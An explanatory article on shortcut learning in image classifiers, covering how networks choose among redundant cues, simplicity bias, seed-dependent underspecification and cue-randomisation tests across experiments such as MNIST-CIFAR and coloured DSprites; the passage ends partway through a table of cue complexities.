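# Shortcut learning in image classifiers with redundant cues

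## Redundant cues and how to tell which one a network uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, for which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, finds a rule that fits a large set of labelled examples. Often several rules fit, and the procedure may find one that people didn't intend and that can fail when the pictures change. This is usually called shortcut learning.

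Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They drew 4,000 pictures, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and moons in the top left or bottom right, so either shape or position was enough to classify every picture correctly. The researchers trained a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own adjustable weights, and it labelled every training picture correctly. When they then placed stars and moons all over the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had been using position.

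A convolutional network trained on the same pictures scored 100% on the scattered ones. Networks of this type slide the same small filters across the whole picture, and this one then averaged the filter responses over all positions, which removed most of the information about an object's location before the final decision. The score rules out position as the cue, but it doesn't show whether the network used shape or size. The moons were smaller than the stars, so, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, counting white pixels also separates the two classes, and scattering the objects doesn't change the pixel count. Distinguishing shape from size would require varying the size as well.

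### Why a held-out test set cannot settle the question

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel. It combines them through several layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, to produce a score for each label. The multipliers, called weights, start out random. Training takes a batch of labelled pictures (100 at a time for the stars and moons) and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with further batches, going through the whole set several times. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network trained on the same pictures.

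The loss depends only on the network's output scores and has no term for shape or position. Once the network can use one property of the images to give confident correct answers, the loss is close to zero and further training does little to teach it another. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, tends to make networks stop learning at that point. They compare this to the blocking effect in animals, in which an animal that has learned that a light flash predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

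Researchers usually check a trained network on a held-out test set, a random part of the pictures that isn't used in training. This detects memorisation, because a network that had merely stored its 4,000 training pictures would do badly on new ones. It can't show whether the network uses position or shape, because the held-out pictures come from the same source and their stars also sit top right or bottom left. Two rules that give the same label on every picture from that source will get the same score on any test set drawn from it, however large.

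In *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the argument published in The Gradient, members of the same team wrote that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer location or shape, since both are valid solutions here. Both cues do fit the data, but that doesn't mean a network is equally likely to use either. Position is probably easier for the fully connected network, which can add up the brightness in two of the quarters, subtract the brightness in the other two, and get the label from the sign. This takes one weighted sum, while shape takes more computation. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use the cue that needs the simplest decision boundary, the dividing line between labels. A related idea, *availability*, is how easily a network can extract a cue from the image, as distinct from how well the cue predicts the label.

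### Sufficient, redundant and merely correlated cues

A *cue* is any property or region of an image that carries information about the label, such as a colour, a texture or the left half. A cue is *sufficient* if it alone predicts the label correctly throughout the training data. Two or more sufficient cues in the same images are *redundant*, as shape and position are for the stars and moons. The strictest form of redundancy is a *duplicated* cue, an identical copy placed elsewhere in the same image. The two copies differ only in location, so neither is simpler or more informative. If training keeps favouring one of them, the cause must be its location or how the network was built and trained.

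A merely correlated cue doesn't always match the label. For example, most but not all photographs of cows have grass in them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) defines *cue precision* as the probability that cue and label match. A sufficient cue has precision 1 on the training data. In a two-way task with balanced labels, such a cue carries one bit of information about the label, while a cue of precision 0.9 carries about 0.53 bits and a cue of precision 0.5 carries none. A network that uses only a cue of precision 0.9 gets a tenth of the held-out pictures wrong, which lowers its score. If two cues are both sufficient, a network can use either one without this loss of accuracy, so the score doesn't show which one it uses.

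Correlated cues can also cause failures when they aren't redundant. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the ink adds real information, and a network must use it to get the best achievable score on that dataset. One would then expect every well-trained network to have the same defect. When cues are redundant, the intended rule scores as well as any other, and retraining may produce networks with different defects.

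Training networks from different seeds gives a rough test of whether the data determine which cue a network uses. If the networks have the same held-out score but behave differently on images where the cues predict different labels, the data did not determine the cue. If they all behave alike, the test is inconclusive, because the architecture or the training procedure may have led them all to the same cue.

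### A shortcut relative to what?

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training distribution, is not the intended rule, and can fail elsewhere. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the network's makers intended. If the makers of the star and moon network had wanted it to detect position, it would have been a complete success, because nothing in the pictures marks position as the wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues likewise place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder".

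The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) argues that when cues are redundant in the training data, no training method can ensure that a network uses the intended one without extra information. Suppose a grid has shapes along one side and colours along the other, and the training images come only from the diagonal, so that each shape always appears in its own colour. Someone who chooses the task after training can always pick the cue the network did not adopt, and the network will fail. A handful of images from off the diagonal would be one source of the extra information. Mucsányi and colleagues add that conference papers often claim to have solved the problem from diagonal data alone, but usually rely on an unstated assumption about which cue is the right one.

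*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that proposes a taxonomy, notes that researchers generally use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026), Li, Gai and Zhang distinguish three older definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails when the distribution changes, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny changes to the image can disrupt. They propose a definition in which a cue is a shortcut only relative to another cue.

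A trained network's shortcut bias can be measured with pairs of images that differ in one of two cues, A and B, and match in the other. Each cue has as many possible values as there are labels. A pair's score starts at 1 if the network gives both images the same label and 0 if it doesn't, then drops by 1 if the true labels are the same. S_A is the average score over pairs in which A differs and B is the same, and S_B is the average over pairs in which B differs and A is the same. Cue A is a shortcut relative to B when S_A is smaller than S_B, and the size of the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A) / 2.

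In the stars and moons example, A is position (which pair of quarters the object is in), B is shape, and shape is the true label. The network classifies by position. It gives different labels to two stars in different positions, although their true labels match, so S_A = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same label to a star and a moon in the same position, although their true labels differ, so S_B = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, the maximum. If position were the true label instead, both averages would be 0 for the same network, and so would the bias.

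This definition requires pairs of images that differ in one cue but not the other. The training data contain no such pairs because redundant cues always agree there, so measuring the bias requires new images in which the cues disagree. The definition also applies to a particular trained network, so position can be a shortcut for a network trained from one seed but not for a network trained from another.

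Li and colleagues also prove that a core feature, one that matches the true label everywhere, can never be a shortcut relative to anything, and that any network with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to the core feature. That shortcut need not be a cue a person would recognise, because their definition of a feature includes any function of the image with the right number of values.

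### Many good models

Many models with about the same error can often describe the same data in different ways, a problem that predates deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. With 30 variables, about 140,000 regressions are possible that use five of them. Breiman gave an example of three such equations whose errors are within 1% of one another. No variable appears in all three, so they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

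*Underspecification* describes the same problem from the point of view of the person training the network. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar held-out performance. Which predictor it returns then depends on choices that nobody considered important, such as the random seed. Redundant cues are an especially clear example if the network is large enough to learn any of them.

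D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On the standard test images, the copies' mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the effect depends on which alteration is tested. A copy's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

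These results show that the copies differ in ways the standard test misses, but not that they use different cues, since accuracy on pixelated photographs could vary for other reasons. A language experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of the language model BERT that score how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each version's association of professions with men or women followed real employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, while performance on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. These tests target a particular cue, and reliance on it changes with the seed.

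*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes several things that the term "Rashomon effect" covers. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, including small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Within each CIFAR-10 pool, accuracy had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Apicella and colleagues measured how many of the networks were near the best, how often these disagreed on a label, and whether networks that agreed on a label associated it with the same parts of the input. They found that having more good models need not mean more disagreement of either kind. To compare which parts of the input the networks associated with a label, they used attribution maps, which score each part of an image by its estimated contribution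 to the output. They caution that a difference between two maps doesn't prove a difference in mechanism.

### A left patch and a right patch

Suppose every picture has a patch on its left side and a patch on its right, each either red or blue. In training, the two patches always match, and their colour gives the label. Half the pictures have red patches and half have blue. This is a duplicated cue, so a network can score 100% on held-out pictures by reading the left patch, the right patch, or both, and we can't tell from the score which it does.

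*Cue randomisation* means replacing one cue with a value unrelated to the label and measuring how far accuracy falls. For example, a coin toss can decide the colour of the left patch while the right patch and the label are left unchanged. In about half the images, the left patch keeps its original colour and the patches still agree. The rest are *conflict images*, in which two cues that always agreed in training point to different labels.

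The left patch is now random, so a network that uses only that patch scores 50%, while one that uses only the right patch still scores 100%. A network that weights both equally is always right when the patches agree and right half the time when they conflict. The patches agree in half the images, so this network scores ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

| | Ordinary held-out pictures | Left patch randomised | Right patch randomised |
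|---|---|---|---|
| Left-only network | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Right-only network | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Network that weighs both equally | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Average over a group, half left-only and half right-only | 100% | 75% | 75% |

For a network that relies partly on each patch, let *w* be the share of conflict images on which its answer matches the left patch. If the network is always right when the patches agree, it scores 1 − *w*/2 with the left patch randomised and ½ + *w*/2 with the right patch randomised. *w* is a simple measure of *reliance*, the degree to which a network's output depends on a given cue (published experiments use more formal versions). It can also be measured directly with the method Mucsányi and colleagues recommend, which scores the network's answers on conflict images alone, once against the labels the left patch implies and once against those the right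 patch implies. A network that uses only the left patch scores 100% against the left patch's labels and 0% against the right's.

Blanking out a patch is a poorer test than randomising it. A network that uses both patches can still answer from one when the other is blanked, so it may well score 100% whichever patch is removed, wrongly suggesting that neither matters. Measuring *decodability*, which is how accurately a simple classifier can read a cue from the network's internal activations, doesn't establish whether the network uses that cue. The right patch may be perfectly decodable even if the network's output never depends on it.

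A network can also score 75% on both tests without guessing. One that answers "red" whenever at least one patch is red gets this score because "red" is correct on half of the conflict images. Sorting the conflict images by which side is red reveals this rule.

Misreading the bottom row of the table is the more serious mistake. Suppose that of ten networks trained from different seeds, five use only the left patch and five use only the right. The group averages 75% on each test, the same as ten networks that each weigh both patches equally, even though no network in the group does that. If the left patch becomes unreliable after one of these networks is deployed, its accuracy will be either 50% or 100%, depending on the seed. The results therefore have to be reported for each network separately.

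Real training runs do split like this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) re-randomised the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on text that included some multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the training mix, one cluster of copies scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, and another scored at or above the 25% chance level. An average over all 80 copies would fall between the two clusters and would not describe either of them.

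Combining the networks instead of averaging their scores doesn't help much. If five left-only and five right-only networks vote with equal weight, they tie on every conflict image, and accuracy is again 75%. That is worse than the right-only networks do alone when the left patch is unreliable. D'Amour (2021) argues more generally in *Revisiting Rashomon* that averaging contradictory models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer, and reports that where networks varied a lot on such tests, the averaged model could do worse than the best single one.

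Three seeds that agree are weak evidence that a preference is fixed. If each seed is equally likely to give a left-only or a right-only network, three runs will all agree one time in four. The chance falls to one in 16 with five runs and one in 512 with ten.

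## A digit stacked on a photograph

The left and right patches in the last example were equally easy to read. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used cue randomisation on images whose two cues differ greatly in difficulty. The top half of each image is a small greyscale handwritten digit from MNIST, and the bottom half is a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with an automobile and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so the two halves are redundant cues. The training set has 50,000 of these MNIST-CIFAR images and the test set has 10,000.

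### Accuracy, AUC and logits

Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from the dataset. They call the network's accuracy on the altered images *randomised accuracy*.

Accuracy can miss a network's weak dependence on the photograph. Suppose a network computes a single score, called a logit, and answers "truck" when the score is positive. The digit 1 adds 10 to the score and the digit 0 subtracts 10, while a photograph of a truck adds 1 and a photograph of an automobile subtracts 1. The digit always decides the sign, so this network scores 100% with the photographs randomised and 50% with the digits randomised, the same as a network that doesn't use the photograph.

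*Randomised AUC* (area under the curve) depends on how the network ranks the altered images, not on whether their scores are above or below zero. It is the area under the graph of precision against recall as a cut-off moves down the list of images sorted by score. Precision is the share of images above the cut-off that belong to the truck class, and recall is the share of all truck-class images that are above it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives about 0.5 if the classes are equally common. The example network's AUC with randomised digits is about 0.80, because a truck still scores slightly higher than an automobile with the same digit. An AUC of 0.5 would rule out even this small use of the photograph.

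The example network has an AUC of 1.00 when the photographs are randomised, so the AUC doesn't show that the network depends weakly on them. This dependence would show in the logits, because half of the scores of 11 would drop to 9. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the distribution of logits before and after randomising each half of the image.

Shah and colleagues tested four convolutional networks designed for photographs. They built two more versions of the dataset, with different digits or objects, to check that the result didn't depend on one pairing. The table gives the AUCs they report.

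| Network | Photograph randomised (all three versions) | Digit randomised: 0 + automobile, 1 + truck | Digit randomised: 1 + automobile, 4 + truck | Digit randomised: 0 + airplane, 1 + ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Consistent with this, randomising the photograph left the distribution of the logits almost unchanged, and randomising the digit shuffled the logits between the two classes. The reported spread of the AUC with randomised photographs is 0.00 for every network and version, so there is no sign that some runs used the digit and others the photograph.

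The photographs were learnable without the digits: GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it to tell the automobiles from the trucks using the photographs alone. They also searched for a single small alteration that could be added to any image to make DenseNet121 misclassify it. In the alteration they found, 99.3% of the strength was in the digit pixels.

### Simplicity as a number of linear pieces

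Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. If the cue is a single number, each piece is a cut-off. In their linear cue, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut-off at zero is enough. In a "k-slab" cue, the two classes alternate along the number line in k stretches, so five slabs need four cut-offs and seven need six.

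They then made datasets in which each example is a list of 50 such numbers. In one, the first number is a linear cue and the other 49 are five-slab cues, each sufficient to predict the label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all had an AUC of 1.00 when the 49 slab cues were randomised, and about 0.5 when the linear cue was randomised. A wide fully connected network still used only the linear cue when there were 249 slab cues. When they removed the linear cue, networks learned the slab cues from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

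Another dataset had one five-slab cue and 49 seven-slab cues. The networks used only the five-slab cue, though they had ignored cues of that kind when a linear cue was present. So in these experiments, whether the networks used a cue depended on how simple it was compared with the others in the data.

Shah and colleagues move from slabs to images by analogy, treating the digit as the counterpart of the linear cue and the photograph as the counterpart of the slabs. This is plausible, since handwritten 0s and 1s are easy to separate. But the digits also have higher contrast than the photographs, vary less, and sit on a plain background. The digit may therefore be more available as well as simpler, and results on MNIST-CIFAR can't show which of these properties leads a classifier to rely on it.

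### Why the simpler cue wins

Shah and colleagues prove that the preference arises in one artificial setting. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The first input equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a three-slab cue, which is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 with equal probability for each positive one. The remaining inputs are random noise.

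According to the theorem, after a fixed number of training steps the network very probably makes almost no test errors and has far larger weights on the linear input than on the slab input. The ratio grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. The slab weights hardly change from their small starting values.

This happens because the examples push the two weights differently. Every example that activates a unit pushes its linear weight in the same direction. Positive examples with slab inputs of +1 and −1 push its slab weight in opposite directions, and negative examples, whose slab input is 0, don't push it. A unit with a small slab weight responds about equally to both kinds of positive example, so their pushes nearly cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the contrast as steady growth for the simple cue and fluctuation for the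 complex one. Meanwhile, the growing linear weights bring every example close to the score at which its loss becomes zero, leaving little to train the slab weights.

The proof assumes very small starting weights, large batches and a training set that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs. Only the first layer of weights changes during training. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or photographs.

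Later proofs relax some of these conditions. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) allow any number of complex cues with a wide range of distributions. They assume that the inputs are independent of one another within each class, that exactly one input separates the classes with a single cut-off, and that the gap between the classes is wide enough. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending on that input alone if its training converges.

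The two papers' findings about margins are compatible because they define margin differently. For Shah and colleagues, a small margin means that some examples lie close to the decision boundary, and they criticise the networks for having one when using all the cues would move the boundary further away. For Morwani and colleagues, the margin is the lowest score that any example gets for its correct label when the total size of the weights is fixed, and they show that the network with only one cue has the maximum margin. A linear cue produces a high score with little weight, while a slab cue needs several units that partly cancel one another. Training can maximise this second margin and still leave the network easy to fool with a small change to the input.

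In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) extend the theory to data that no single straight boundary can separate. In their main example, one class clusters at both ends of one axis and the other class at both ends of a second axis. They prove that early in training the units that matter line up along a few directions, however many units the network has. In a simulation with 4,096 units, nearly all ended up along four directions. The proof for the end of training relies on an assumption about how a four-unit network behaves, which they support with experiments.

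### When the simpler cue is less accurate

So far, relying on the simple cue had not lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues next made the linear cue uninformative about the label in a tenth of the examples, so a network using it alone could get at most 95% right. Each of the other 49 inputs was a seven-slab cue that predicted the label perfectly.

The networks still relied on the linear cue. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings on fully connected networks of six sizes and kept the best combination for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when they randomised the linear cue. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when the data did not contain that cue. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the linear cue alone can account for. The networks had evidently memorised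 many of the examples on which the linear cue was uninformative, instead of learning any of the 49 other cues that would have classified them correctly.

Starting from a network that already uses a complex cue only partly prevents this. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-slab cues only, then replaced one of the inputs it didn't use with a clean linear cue and continued training. They also tried starting points that mixed this network's weights with random ones. When at least half of the mixture was random, the final network used only the linear cue. With a larger share of trained weights, it still relied somewhat on the slabs, but much less than before. Even with no random weights, the network started to use the linear cue as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened because the loss was still slightly above zero at the start, so using the new cue could reduce it further.

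### Cues of equal simplicity

A preference for simpler cues can't explain which cue a network uses when all of them are equally simple. In the MS-5 dataset, described in an appendix, every input is a five-slab cue. Networks trained independently on it relied on different inputs, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the networks' random starting weights. The seven-slab network in the previous experiment also left at least one of its equally simple inputs unused, so the researchers could replace that input without lowering the network's accuracy.

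Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, improved accuracy in one experiment but not in another. In the first, the researchers kept the MS-5 training set small so that a single network overfitted and reached only about 75% on test data. Combining five networks improved this by about 15%, and combining ten improved it by about 20%, because the networks used different inputs and made different mistakes. In the second, the training data had perfect seven-slab cues and a linear cue that was uninformative in half of the examples. Single networks again scored about 75%, but ensembles of three, five and ten did no better because every member used the linear cue and got the same examples wrong.

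In this artificial data, the seed visibly affects which cue a network uses only when the cues are equally simple. The MS-5 networks were fully connected and received lists of numbers. Two cues in a picture can need equally simple boundaries and still differ in size, contrast or position, so the experiment doesn't establish that image networks will split between them in the same way.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on examples altered slightly in the way most likely to cause a mistake, didn't change the preference either. When the data contained ten five-slab and ten seven-slab cues, the resulting networks combined several of the five-slab cues and used none of the seven-slab ones. Shah and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks also ignored the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR. Their table lists accuracies near 50% under randomised photographs, which would mean the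 networks relied on the photograph, so the column heading should probably say randomised digits.

### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

A network can retain information about the photograph even when its output doesn't depend on it. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on stacked images from ten classes, each pairing one digit with one kind of photograph. On test images where the digit and photograph were unrelated, a simple classifier using the network's last layer identified the photograph's class about 45% of the time, compared with 10% by chance and about 90% for a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. The digit could be identified about 99% of the time.

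With a mild penalty on large weights in the photograph readout, its accuracy fell by about eight percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. Without the penalty, the accuracy held, but the readout needed much larger weights, which suggests that the photograph's signal had weakened but was still there.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with a method that acts on the largest components of their weight matrices. The middle layers of later networks held substantially more readable information about the photograph than those of earlier networks. On other image data, however, ensembles built this way were no better than ensembles of ordinary networks.

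### How far the result extends

Morwani and colleagues looked for a similar effect in less artificial pictures. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 numbers that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 computes for each picture. On a two-class subset of ImageNet photographs, the network's accuracy was 93.1%. One direction in the 2,048-dimensional space largely determined its answers. Accuracy was still 89.9% when they replaced everything outside that direction with values from another photograph, but it fell to 49.5% when they replaced only the component along that direction. A second network, trained without that direction, still classified the photographs well.

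This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on a single direction, so the more important finding is that the remaining directions were also enough for good accuracy. The direction also combines many of the ResNet-50's features and may not match a cue a person would recognise. Two independently trained networks made nearly the same mistakes, and the less accurate one made about 96% of the errors that the other made. But both received the same 2,048 numbers from the same ResNet-50, so most of the system was identical.

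In an image experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer network did not rely mainly on a very simple cue. The researchers put a coloured two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner of MNIST digits, red for 0 and green for 1 and 2. After they swapped the colours, a network that used only the patch would get every image wrong. Theirs still got 66.6% right, so it classified most images by the digit. One cut-off is enough to tell the two colours apart, but the patch covers only four pixels.

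The score rose to 86% when they trained the network with Adam, a popular alternative to ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam divides the step by the recent size of the gradient, so weights with small gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones. The slab weights in the proof by Shah and colleagues stay small because their gradients are small, so Adam should help. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that it does for two-layer networks on a related dataset of Gaussian clusters, using a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient.

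They also tested Adam on MNIST-CIFAR, with digits that matched the label in only 95% of training images and photographs that always matched it. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of digit and photograph, and the lowest was 0.8% with gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. Adam weakened the preference for the digit, but in the worst group the network still usually classified by the digit, even though the photograph was the better cue. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised the lowest accuracies to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks contained far more information about the photograph than their original predictions had used.

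Shah and colleagues found no benefit from Adam on their slab data. When they randomised the simplest cue, the AUC was between 0.495 and 0.502 for every combination of three optimisers and four activation functions. This is possibly because they rotated their data at random, which mixes every cue into all of the inputs. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which may not favour a complex cue that no longer has its own weights.

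Other optimisers may weaken the bias too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified form of the optimiser Muon in deep linear networks and finds that it learns all the patterns in the data at the same time, whereas ordinary gradient descent learns them one by one, strongest first.

The choice of activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, also matters. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to fit the shape of this function to a given task. They tested this on ten-class collages of digits and photographs. With the usual ReLU, a fully connected network did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. One learned function shifted the network towards the photograph and another towards the digit. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit,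 the simpler cue.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the architecture and isn't an inevitable result of gradient descent. This is compatible with the findings on Adam, since the architecture and the optimizer can each be changed while the other stays fixed. Their method doesn't resolve the ambiguity of redundant cues by itself. They learned each activation function using validation images in which only one of the two tiles predicted the label, and these images supplied the extra information that Mucsányi and colleagues consider necessary.

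Their broader results suggest that removing the bias everywhere would be a mistake. On four standard image datasets, the best learned functions closely resembled those already in use and gave little or no improvement. On regression tasks and many tabular datasets, functions that favoured more complex solutions did clearly better. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that the bias can help on new data from the same source. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes between the bias's roles in different types of image task.

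In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when a network should give up a simple cue. They compare learning to compressing the labels into a short message, which has to describe both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. A complex rule takes longer to describe, but the length of that description is fixed, while the description of a simple rule's errors grows with the number of examples. More data should therefore move a network from an unreliable simple cue to a reliable complex one, and Marty and colleagues report that networks follow this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. If each cue predicts every label on its own, there are no errors to describe, and the network should use the simpler cue however much data there is.

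The theory fits MNIST-CIFAR but is harder to reconcile with the noisy slab experiment. There, the linear cue gave no information about roughly 4,000 of the 40,000 training labels, and listing those labels would take about 4,000 bits. A rule for one slab cue needs only a direction in 50 dimensions and six cut-offs, which is less than 600 bits at ten bits per number. An ideal compressor using this code would have switched to a slab cue, but the networks didn't. Slab rules may take many more bits in whatever code best describes a network, or gradient descent may fail to find the shorter description.

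## Colour, shape, size and orientation as equal cues

MNIST-CIFAR compares only two cues, and they differ in more than simplicity. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation vary independently. They could make any group of these cues redundant in training and then separate them in the test images. The design is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how easily people switch from one sorting rule to another.

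### A small blue triangle

Suppose there are three labels and each cue has three values. In training, label 1 always goes with small red squares, label 2 with medium green triangles and label 3 with large blue ellipses. Scimeca and colleagues call this a *diagonal* dataset, because its images lie on the diagonal of a grid like the one Mucsányi and colleagues describe. Size, shape or colour alone is enough to predict the label. The *off-diagonal* combinations, which never occur in training, are conflict images.

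If the network labels a small blue triangle 1, its answer matches the label that went with small objects in training. A label of 2 matches the shape, and 3 matches the colour. One image isn't enough to show which cue the network generally follows, so Scimeca and colleagues test every combination and calculate an accuracy for each cue. The accuracy for colour is the share of images on which the network gives the label that went with that colour in training, with every combination counting equally.

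No network can score 100% for two cues, because it can give only one label to an image whose cues conflict, such as the small blue triangle. Colour and shape alone make nine combinations, three on the diagonal, where the cues agree, and six off it. A network that always follows colour scores nine out of nine for colour and three out of nine for shape. No network's accuracies for these two cues can add up to more than 133%, since each diagonal image can count towards both and each off-diagonal image towards only one. With L labels, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L for every other cue.

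### Colour in drawings, ethnicity in faces

The images come from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. It has every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours, bringing the total to nearly three million images. They counted orientations that look identical, such as a square before and after a quarter turn, as one. Properties outside the group being tested varied at random. They trained three types of network from 10 random initialisations each: a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer.

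All three architectures relied almost entirely on colour. Accuracy for colour was near 100%. For every other cue, the fully connected network and the transformer scored the 33.3% expected of a network that follows colour alone. ResNet20's answers also depended somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the redundant group, the networks relied mainly on size instead, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same.

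They repeated the experiment with UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. This version used two labels, so each cue had two values. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When ethnicity was left out, the models relied most on gender.

The differences between initialisations were mostly small, and the ranking was the same for every architecture. With 10 runs for each architecture, the ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance.

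No cue dominated in the face images as colour did in the drawings. The networks labelled the diagonal test images with 100% accuracy, which none of the three cues could explain alone. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, but the networks may instead have combined the labelled ones. Three two-valued cues have eight combinations, and a network that follows the majority of the cues agrees with any given cue in six of them. It would score 75% for each of age, gender and ethnicity, and 100% on the diagonal, where all three cues agree.

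Scimeca and colleagues compare their results for ethnicity and colour and conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people with different ethnicity labels can also differ in hair and facial features. Their practical warning holds whether or not skin colour is the reason. If ethnicity and age predict a label equally well in a training set, a network will probably rely more on ethnicity.

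### How many networks follow each cue

Scimeca and colleagues propose an explanation based on how common each kind of network is. Some of the possible settings of a network's weights fit the diagonal data perfectly. Within that set, the settings that follow colour on every image and those that follow shape on every image form separate regions, since no network can do both. If the colour region is much larger, training is more likely to end up in it.

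Their explanation for such a difference comes from earlier theoretical work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a network's weights are random, the probability that it computes the function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where a and b are constants. This upper bound falls exponentially as complexity rises, so complex functions are rare, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

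No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by varying the width of ResNet20. Their estimate is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the smallest version that could learn the cue's labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Place in the preference order | Parameters needed | Place in the basin order |
|---|---|---|---|
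| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

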